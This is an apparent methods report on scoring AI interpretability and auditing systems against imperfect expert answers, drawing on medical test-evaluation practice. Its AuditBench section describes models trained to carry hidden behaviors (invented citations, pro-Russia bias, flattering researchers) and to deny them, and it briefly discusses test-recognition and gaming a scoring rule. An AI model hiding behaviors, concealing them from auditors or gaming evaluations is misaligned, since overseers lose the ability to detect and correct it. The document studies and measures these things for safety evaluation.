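The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts' groups. A correlation of 0.74 means that in about 87% of pairs of runs, the run with the better silhouette score also agrees more with the experts. For Pythia-160M this happens in about 52% of pairs, which is no better than chance (p = 0.81). The experts' groups for that model's circuit may be poor, since the circuit includes the disputed head (2,6), or the swap test may not work well on that model, but we can't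 tell which from the correlation alone.

Validating any arbiter against the experts raises this problem. The four positive correlations are encouraging, but they support the swap test only if the experts' groups are mostly right. An evaluator who doubts the experts needs other evidence that the test works.

The swap test can show whether heads in a group are interchangeable, but not what they do. A system could group the name movers correctly, describe them as previous-token heads, and still get a perfect score. The test also covers only attention heads, not MLPs. Swapping two heads that have little influence on the output changes little, so they will look alike whatever their functions. Two heads in distant layers may look different even if they have the same function, because each is adapted to the information available at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof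 of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs.

### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

Other explanations concern a model's behavior and not its components, such as "the model makes this coding error because the parameter names mislead it". If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated pipeline that collects thousands of such tests:

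1. It runs a model on a set of prompts, with 30 responses per prompt.
2. Another model reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The researchers' answer key contains only the measured results of the edits. It includes nobody's opinion about the cause, which avoids the problem of faulty expert answers. The researchers do not treat the agent's explanations as correct, because many probably leave out details or are partly wrong.

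They used the key to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript, a behavior and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made from the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools sometimes pointed to the right cause, but at other times they missed it or misled the predictor.

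The same design could compare an expert's explanation with a system's. The evaluator would ask one predictor to forecast the results of 100 edits with no explanation, then with the expert's, then with the system's. Suppose it gets 70, 74 and 81 right. The evaluator needs the run with no explanation to avoid crediting either explanation for the 70 forecasts the predictor could get right without it. The system's seven-point lead over the expert could also be due to chance. If the two explanations led to different results on 15 edits, and the system's was better on 11, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

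The choice of edits must be fair too. An agent tends to choose edits that test its own theory, so if only the system proposes them, the expert's explanation may not cover most of them. The system and the expert could propose equal numbers of edits, or someone who has read neither explanation could write them all.

Thirty responses are enough to detect large changes but not moderate ones. If a behavior falls from 27 of 30 responses to 3, the edit clearly matters. If it falls from 15 to 9, the 20-point drop is smaller than its 24-point margin of error, so the edit may have had no effect.

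A correct forecast does not prove that an explanation is complete, and forecasting is a different skill from explaining. CHIVE trained two models to predict the effects of edits, and both improved in settings they had not trained on. Training models to explain their own behavior gave weaker and mixed results.

Some claims cannot be tested by editing the prompt, such as "the model behaved well because it recognized that this was a test". Checking this claim would require a version of the scenario that looks real to the model, and the researchers point out that this is hard when the scenario involves serious harm. Prompt edits also cannot determine which attention head is responsible for a behavior, so the evaluator has to intervene inside the network to find out.

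### Networks built from a known program

Researchers can also build a network around a known mechanism, so the reference answer comes from the network's design. Khan and colleagues did this in June 2026 with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small circuits with 163 labeled components.

Each circuit starts as a short program for a task such as counting, sorting or matching. A compiler turns the program into a transformer, with a known component for each step. Compiled networks have unnatural weights, so an earlier benchmark contains new transformers trained to use the same components for the same steps and penalized if other components contributed. Khan and colleagues traced each component back to its step in the program and described its role.

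One of the circuits calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. An agent has to give each component one of five tags (here "indicator" and "aggregator"), describe its role in words, and say what the whole circuit does. Two language models score the written answers, and the lower score counts.

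| Model behind the agent | Components with the right tag | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

An agent that tagged every component "mapper" would get 44% of the tags right, so tag accuracy can make weak agents look better than they are. Qwen got two-thirds of the tags right but described few roles well. Keeping the lower of two judges' scores makes the descriptions look somewhat worse than they are. If each judge independently rejects 10% of correct descriptions, 19% of correct descriptions fail. Khan and colleagues accept these wrongful rejections because they consider it more harmful to credit a wrong mechanism. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents would probably do better.

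This benchmark is suited to measuring sensitivity and specificity, because an evaluator can write true and false claims about each component and check them against the program. Memorization is also less of a risk than with famous circuits, and Khan and colleagues left out the two IOI circuits to avoid that risk.

The reference answers still depend on the training having worked. If a component learned something besides its intended step, the program would describe only part of what the component does. The circuits are also tiny, with about two components on average and ten at most. An agent that scores well can recover a simple mechanism, but it may not be able to explain a component with several functions in a large language model.

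Before an evaluator relies on a patching experiment to settle disputes about GPT-2, they can also run it on constructed circuits, where each component's role is known, and count how often it gives the wrong result. They could check the swap test in the same way on constructed circuits with several attention heads. This would provide independent evidence, which a comparison with expert labels cannot.

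### Planting a behavior for an auditor to find

For auditing systems, the equivalent of a constructed circuit is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a particular way. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted such behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. These include inventing citations on AI safety, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

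The researchers trained each behavior into the model in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with the behavior. Each model then had one of two kinds of further training to keep it from admitting the behavior when asked. This makes four versions of each of the 14 behaviors, or 56 models.

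The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the auditor's predictions and marks the run as a success if any of them strongly implies the planted behavior. Vague predictions do not count, so "the model is biased" would fail, while "the model favors Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy" should pass.

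The three best tools each used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and they raised the success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse. One tool, which altered this activity to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

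In some runs, the tool produced evidence that pointed directly to the planted behavior, but the auditor did not use the tool enough or drew the wrong conclusion. An evaluator who scored only the tool's output would overestimate how well the whole system works.

How the researchers planted the behavior affected the auditor's success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which version most resembles a model that developed a fault on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

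### How a planted answer can be wrong

Medical researchers plant answers too, by adding a parasite to a blood sample or deliberately infecting an animal. Vital, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Leishmania in dogs*, list the assumptions behind such studies, and each has a counterpart here:

| Assumption in medicine | Counterpart for planted behaviors |
|---|---|
| Adding the parasite, or infecting the animal, worked | The training produced the intended behavior |
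| The sample from an infected animal contains the parasite | The behavior appears in the conversations that the auditor has |
| The parasite did not get into the other samples | The behavior did not spread to the comparison models |
| The uninfected animals have no hidden infection | The comparison models have no faults of their own |

These assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. When Vital and colleagues studied naturally infected dogs, their DNA test gave more false positives than they expected, which they traced to some batches with subtle signs of contamination. The test's specificity was 81% to 82% in those batches and 95% to 96% in the rest. They estimated that 50% to 70% of the samples from infected dogs contained no parasite or parasite DNA, so even a perfect laboratory test would have missed those infections.

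*The training may not have worked.* If 5 of the 56 models had not learned their behavior, a perfect auditor would score only 91%. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this by putting each model in 50 situations that should trigger its behavior, and all 56 showed it more often than the original Llama did. But they wrote these situations with much the same automated process that produced the training conversations, so a model could pass the check and still rarely show the behavior in differently worded conversations. Situations from another source would be a stronger test.

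A behavior the model has may not appear during the audit. If it shows up in 5% of relevant conversations and the auditor has 20 of them, there is a 36% chance of it never appearing. The miss still counts against the auditor, even though a more skilled auditor could not have found the behavior in those 20 conversations. Reporting how often each model shows its behavior lets readers distinguish these cases from oversights.

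Training meant to plant one behavior may produce others, as happened in AuditBench. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to search 11,060 audit transcripts for behavior that nobody had planted. Some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote an invented reply from the user. This occurred in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with one of the two kinds of further training.

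The cause was a bug in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for those models had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false positives.

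The bug seems to have had little effect on the overall result. When Sheshadri and colleagues first released the benchmark in March 2026, the auditor succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone, close to the corrected 35.5%. Tools that used a helper model were already the best. But the answer key was incomplete for the affected models. An auditor that reported the invented replies would have received no credit for describing a real and frequent fault.

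Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove whatever faults the original Llama already had, which they acknowledge complicates the definition of success. Comparisons of three retrained models with the original also revealed side effects of the retraining. The models' responses sometimes included made-up facts that the models had no information about, such as their number of parameters, or went off topic.

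### Scoring findings that nobody planted

AuditBench neither rewards nor penalizes findings other than the planted behavior. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but its scores cannot show how often an auditor is right. Suppose an auditor makes ten predictions in each of 100 runs, and 58 of the 1,000 predictions match the planted behavior. If 100 of the others describe real faults, 15.8% of its predictions are correct. Counting every extra finding as a false alarm would give 5.8%.

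The evaluator can test each extra finding by running new prompts on both the audited model and the original model before training.

| Result of the test | How to count the finding |
|---|---|
| The behavior recurs in the audited model but not in the original | Correct, and probably a side effect of the training |
| The behavior recurs in both models | Correct, but the training did not cause it |
| The behavior does not recur | A false alarm, if the test reproduced the reported conditions |

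The auditor's reports need enough detail to make this possible. Sheshadri and colleagues tell their auditor to record what triggers each behavior, quote the model's responses, and list similar prompts that did not trigger it. A confession from the model is not enough to confirm a finding, because some confessions in their experiments were false.

Apart from the invented replies, most of the extra findings in AuditBench were probably not real. When the researchers tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 new responses, the findings recurred less than 1% of the time. Some could still be real behaviors with a narrow trigger that the new prompts missed.

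If the evaluator adds confirmed findings to the answer key, they should investigate the extra findings of every auditor in the comparison. Otherwise the key will favor the auditor whose findings they checked, just as discrepant resolution does.

An auditor can also find a planted behavior by luck. Flattery, one of the 14 behaviors, is an easy guess for almost any chatbot. To measure how often lucky guesses occur, the evaluator can run the same auditor on the original model and compare its predictions with each planted behavior. If the auditor names flattery in 30% of those runs, a 30% success rate on the model trained to flatter is no evidence that it detected the planted behavior.

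Measuring an auditor's false alarm rate requires many models with nothing planted in them. The audit by Treutlein and colleagues flagged neither of its two benign models, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. If an auditor flagged none of 60 benign models, the rate could be at most about 5%. The evaluator would first have to check that those models are benign, because finding a genuine fault in one is not a false alarm.

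## Choosing a method and reporting the score

The best way to score a system against doubtful expert answers depends mainly on whether a trusted arbiter exists and how many claims it can check. Five methods are enough for evaluating AI explanations, although medical researchers have many more. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 for studies that apply a gold standard to only some patients, but clinical researchers had used few of them.

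### Which method to use

Unless an experiment can cheaply settle every claim, the evaluator should take the first row of this table that applies.

| What the evaluator has | Method | What has to be true | Sign that it is not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted arbiter that costs too much to run on every claim | Check random samples of both agreements and disagreements | The arbiter is right much more often than the system | The arbiter gets claims with known answers wrong, or changes its verdict when it repeats a check |
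| The experts' error rates, from an earlier check | Correct the score with the formulas | The experts and the system err independently, and the rates apply to these claims | A corrected score is above 100%, or the system is wrong more often where the experts are wrong |
| Several checks that use different kinds of evidence | Combine them by a rule fixed in advance | The checks err on different claims, and none depends on the system | The checks agree with one another more often than their error rates allow |
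| Many claims and several raters, but no arbiter | Latent class analysis | The model assumes the right pattern of shared errors | Models that fit about equally well give different error rates |
| Few claims and no arbiter | Report agreement, with bounds on accuracy | The experts are wrong no more often than the evaluator assumes | Confirmed expert errors exceed the assumed maximum |

The arbiter comes first because an evaluator can test it on claims with known answers, while the assumptions behind the other methods are harder to test.

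To check for the sign in the third row, the evaluator calculates how often the experts and the second check would agree if their errors were independent. In the running example, that is about 77% of claims. If they agree on 95%, they are either much more accurate than the evaluator thought or wrong about the same claims.

For latent class analysis, the FDA recommends reporting the range of results from several models. In the melioidosis study described earlier, that means reporting culture's sensitivity as 60% to 74%, not only the 67% from the best-fitting model.

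The absence of a warning sign proves little. If one appears, the evaluator can fall back on the method in the last row, which requires only a maximum for the experts' error rate.

### Percent agreement

US regulators have a simple rule for a new test that researchers compare with an imperfect one: call the results agreement, not accuracy. In its final guidance of 2007, FDA recommends two figures. *Positive percent agreement* is the share of the reference's positive results that are also positive on the new test. *Negative percent agreement* is the same for negative results. In the running example they are

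$$\text{positive percent agreement} = \frac{516}{600} = 86.0\% \qquad \text{negative percent agreement} = \frac{326}{400} = 81.5\%$$

The calculation is the same as for apparent sensitivity and specificity, but the names matter because a reader who sees "sensitivity 86%" will assume that the system misses 14% of true claims, when it misses 5%.

The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone. In its example, two tests each agree with the reference on 96.5% of 572 people, but one has 67.8% positive agreement and 99.8% negative agreement, while the other has 97.6% and 96.4%. The score also depends on whose answers serve as the reference. The system agrees with 86.0% of the experts' "true" answers, while the experts agree with 87.5% (516 of 590) of the system's "true" answers.

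FDA lists four practices to avoid when the reference is not good enough to count as a reference standard:

- calling the results sensitivity and specificity;
- dropping unclear results;
- calculating performance from results revised by discrepant resolution;
- comparing the test with a procedure that uses the test's own result.

The FDA's 2003 draft had the same list without the second item. For unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating the figures twice, first counting those results as positive and then as negative.

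The draft allows the terms sensitivity and specificity only if the benchmark has a negligible risk of error. The final version allows them if the benchmark is a "reference standard", meaning the best available method, even if that method makes mistakes. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls this misleading, and the criticism seems right. Published expert explanations may well be the best available account of a circuit, but that does not make 86.0% the system's sensitivity. Evaluators of AI explanations should follow the draft's stricter rule.

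Obradović also objects that FDA suggests no corrections for an imperfect reference. This is slightly too strong, because FDA does in rare cases allow estimates based on a comparison test's known error rates. The draft warns that the usual correction assumes the two tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful when both tests measure much the same thing, as experts and interpretability agents often do.

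The guidance is for makers of medical tests, and even they do not have to follow it.

### Reporting standards for AI tests

Medical journals also use a 30-item checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the AI version puts extra emphasis on where the data came from, how people labeled it, and whether the researchers tested the system on outside data. The labeling matters most for explanations of a model. Readers need to know who wrote the reference answers, which experiments they relied on, and whether the system could have seen those answers in training.

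*Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight additions to the 2015 checklist. Under one, researchers would state whether the reference is imperfect and how they dealt with its limitations. Under another, they would report an AI test's performance over time. An evaluator can do this by naming the exact version of the system and repeating the test when the version changes.

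### What a score proves when little is known

Suppose the evaluator has only the agreement rate of 84.2% and good reason to think that the experts are wrong on at most 12% of the claims. On true-or-false claims, each wrong reference answer changes the system's score by one mark, because the system either gained an undeserved mark by agreeing with it or lost a deserved one by disagreeing.

The worst case is that all 120 expert errors are among the 842 agreements. The system is then right on 842 − 120 = 722 claims. In the best case, all 120 are among the 158 disagreements, and the system is right on 842 + 120 = 962. Its accuracy is therefore between 72.2% and 96.2%. In general, if the experts are wrong on at most a share $e$ of the claims,

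$$\text{agreement rate} - e \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{agreement rate} + e$$

with limits of 0% and 100%. This does not require independent errors.

The range is wide, but it can still show that a system is less accurate than the experts. If the experts' error rate is at most 12%, this is true of any system that scores below 76%. No score can prove that a system is more accurate than the experts, because the system might share all of their mistakes, so proving that requires an arbiter.

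Obradović derives the narrowest possible ranges for sensitivity and specificity when the reference's error rates are known. In the running example, the experts wrongly reject 60 true claims and wrongly accept 60 false ones. At best, the 516 claims that both the system and the experts call true are all true, and the system also recognizes the 60 true claims that the experts rejected, so its sensitivity is 576/600, or 96.0%. At worst, 60 of the 516 are false and the system misses the 60 true claims that the experts rejected, so its sensitivity is 456/600, or 76.0%. The same reasoning gives a specificity between 66.5% and 96.5%. Sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together because the number of claims the system called true is fixed at 590.

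Evidence about shared errors narrows the range. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. If that holds for both true and false claims here, the system's accuracy is at most its agreement rate, 84.2%. An evaluator might suspect this tendency in a system trained on the experts' papers, but should test for it by counting how many known expert errors the system repeats.

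The ranges can be narrow, and an uncorrected figure can fall outside them. Obradović applied the method to a rapid COVID-19 test whose makers had compared it with PCR, and assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives. The test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections, but under these assumptions the real figure was between 20% and 23.9%.

Checking only the disagreements also narrows the possible range of the system's accuracy. If a perfect arbiter finds that the system is right on 114 of the 158 disagreements, and the experts made at most 120 errors in total, then at most six expert errors remain among the claims where the system and the experts agree. The system's accuracy is therefore between 95.0% and 95.6%. The lower limit depends heavily on the assumed maximum number of expert errors, and it drops to 92.0% if the experts could be wrong on 15% of claims.

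### Ranges that start from the real accuracy

Researchers increasingly use language models to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, then use those diagnoses as labels for scoring image-reading AI. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) also calculate best and worst cases, but for the opposite question. They assume they know the image model's real accuracy and ask what score it could get against imperfect labels.

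Their widest range, 37 percentage points, occurred when 10% of cases were positive, the labels had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the image model had 95% for both. The table compares that case with the running example, where the system also has 95% for both. The last row applies Obradović's formulas to the score in the row above.

| | Running example | Chavoshi and colleagues' widest case |
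|---|---|---|
| Possible measured sensitivity if the real one is 95% | 85% to 93% | 63% to 100% |
| Measured sensitivity if errors are independent | 86% | 65% |
| Possible real sensitivity, given that measured value | 76% to 96% | 43% to 98% |

The first row helps in planning a test because it shows how misleading the score could be. An evaluator who already has a score needs the last row, which gives a wider range in both cases. Treating the 37-point range as the uncertainty about a system's real sensitivity would understate that uncertainty.

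Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting. The measured sensitivity was usually too low, but the trials assumed independent errors.

Their abstract attributes a perfect model's measured sensitivity of about 53% to labels with 95% specificity, but the specificity should be 90%, which appears in the results section and matches the arithmetic. With 95% specificity, the measured sensitivity would be 69%.

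### How to credit a disagreement

A fairer rule than ordinary scoring or discrepant resolution treats agreements and disagreements alike:

1. A disagreement costs the system nothing until the arbiter has checked it. Until then, the evaluator lists it as unsettled.
2. The system gets the mark if the arbiter confirms its answer and loses it if the arbiter confirms the experts' answer.
3. The arbiter runs the same blind check on a random sample of the agreements, and the evaluator reduces the credit for all agreements by the share that turn out to be wrong.

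If there are $A$ agreements and $D$ disagreements, and the arbiter confirms the system's answer in shares $g$ and $s$ of those it checks, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{A\,g + D\,s}{A + D}$$

If the arbiter cannot check every disagreement, it should check a random sample, and the evaluator should apply the result to the rest. Dropping the unchecked disagreements would be a serious mistake, because if none were checked, the system in the running example would score 836/842, or 99.3%.

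The rule meets the FDA's conditions for an unbiased estimate, provided the arbiter is good enough to count as a reference standard. It also makes a useless arbiter easy to detect, because an arbiter that chose at random would give every system a score of about 50%.

The system's own experiments should not count as confirmation of its explanation. Khan and colleagues found that agents usually form reasonable hypotheses but often fail when testing them, because their plans are incomplete or their code doesn't run. The researchers advise against accepting a plausible explanation without a successful causal test, and want failed experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

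If the rule gives a mark for a confirmed disagreement and no penalty for an unchecked one, a developer might train a system to contradict the experts whenever it is unsure.

However, contradicting the experts at random would not raise the system's score. If the system reversed its answer on 100 of the claims where it agreed with the experts, its score would fall from 95% to about 85%, because about 99 of those answers were right. If the experts are right about a claim with probability $p$, agreeing earns $p$ marks on average and disagreeing earns $1-p$. Disagreeing therefore raises the expected score only when the experts are more likely wrong than right, which is when an evaluator would want the system to disagree. Under discrepant resolution, by contrast, agreeing always earns a full mark, so the best strategy is to copy the experts.

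This reply depends on a fair arbiter. If the arbiter wrongly accepts half of the system's mistaken challenges, the system benefits from disagreeing whenever $p$ is below two-thirds, which is another reason to keep the arbiter blind.

The system could produce hundreds of vague findings beyond the fixed list of claims, so any finding outside the list should get credit only if the arbiter confirms it. The evaluator should report both the number and the share confirmed.

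### An example report

The figures here are invented and continue the running example. The report would open with its main result:

*The system agreed with the published explanations on 84.2% of 1,000 claims. A blind check of 358 of these claims puts the system's accuracy at 94.8% (95% interval 92.6% to 95.4%) and the experts' at 87.8% (85.6% to 88.4%).*

Next come the counts, with the arbiter's findings beside the original results, which remain unchanged.

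| Experts say | System says | Claims | Checked | Arbiter says true | Arbiter says false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 516 | 123 | 122 | 1 |
| True | False | 84 | 84 | 27 | 57 |
| False | True | 74 | 74 | 57 | 17 |
| False | False | 326 | 77 | 1 | 76 |

The remaining details fit in a second table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Name, version and date of the test. Three runs agreed with the experts on 84.2%, 83.4% and 84.9% of claims. The evaluator chose the first for the main analysis before seeing any results. |
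| Claims | 1,020 claims about attention heads in two small language models. Two researchers fixed the wording, inputs and pass marks before running the system. |
| Reference answers | Published circuit analyses, based mostly on attention patterns and patching. Known to contain errors. |
| Judge | None. The system gave true-or-false verdicts, and two researchers independently derived the experts' verdicts from the papers. |
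| Positive percent agreement | 516/600 = 86.0% (83.0% to 88.5%) |
| Negative percent agreement | 326/400 = 81.5% (77.4% to 85.0%) |
| Unanswered claims | 20, of which the experts call 12 true. Counting all 20 as "true" gives agreements of 86.3% and 79.9%. Counting them as "false" gives 84.3% and 81.9%. |
| Arbiter | Patching experiments on new prompts, run without knowing either side's answer. They checked all 158 disagreements and a random 200 of the 842 agreements. |
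| Reliability of the arbiter | Correct on all 150 claims about circuits built from known programs, so its error rate on such claims is probably below 2%. Repeating 60 random checks gave the same verdicts. |
| Failed experiments | Nine crashed and ran successfully the second time. The logs are public. |
| Disagreements | The system was right on 114 and the experts on 44. |
| Shared mistakes | Two in the 200 agreements checked, which suggests about 8 in all 842. There could be as many as 30. |
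| Estimated sensitivity and specificity | 94.8% and 94.7% |
| Signs of copying | The system repeated 2 of 30 expert errors that researchers had found without using it. With no experimental results to read, it could state the published role of 9 of 60 heads. |
| Limits | The intervals cover only the sampling of agreements, not errors by the arbiter. The results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of component. |
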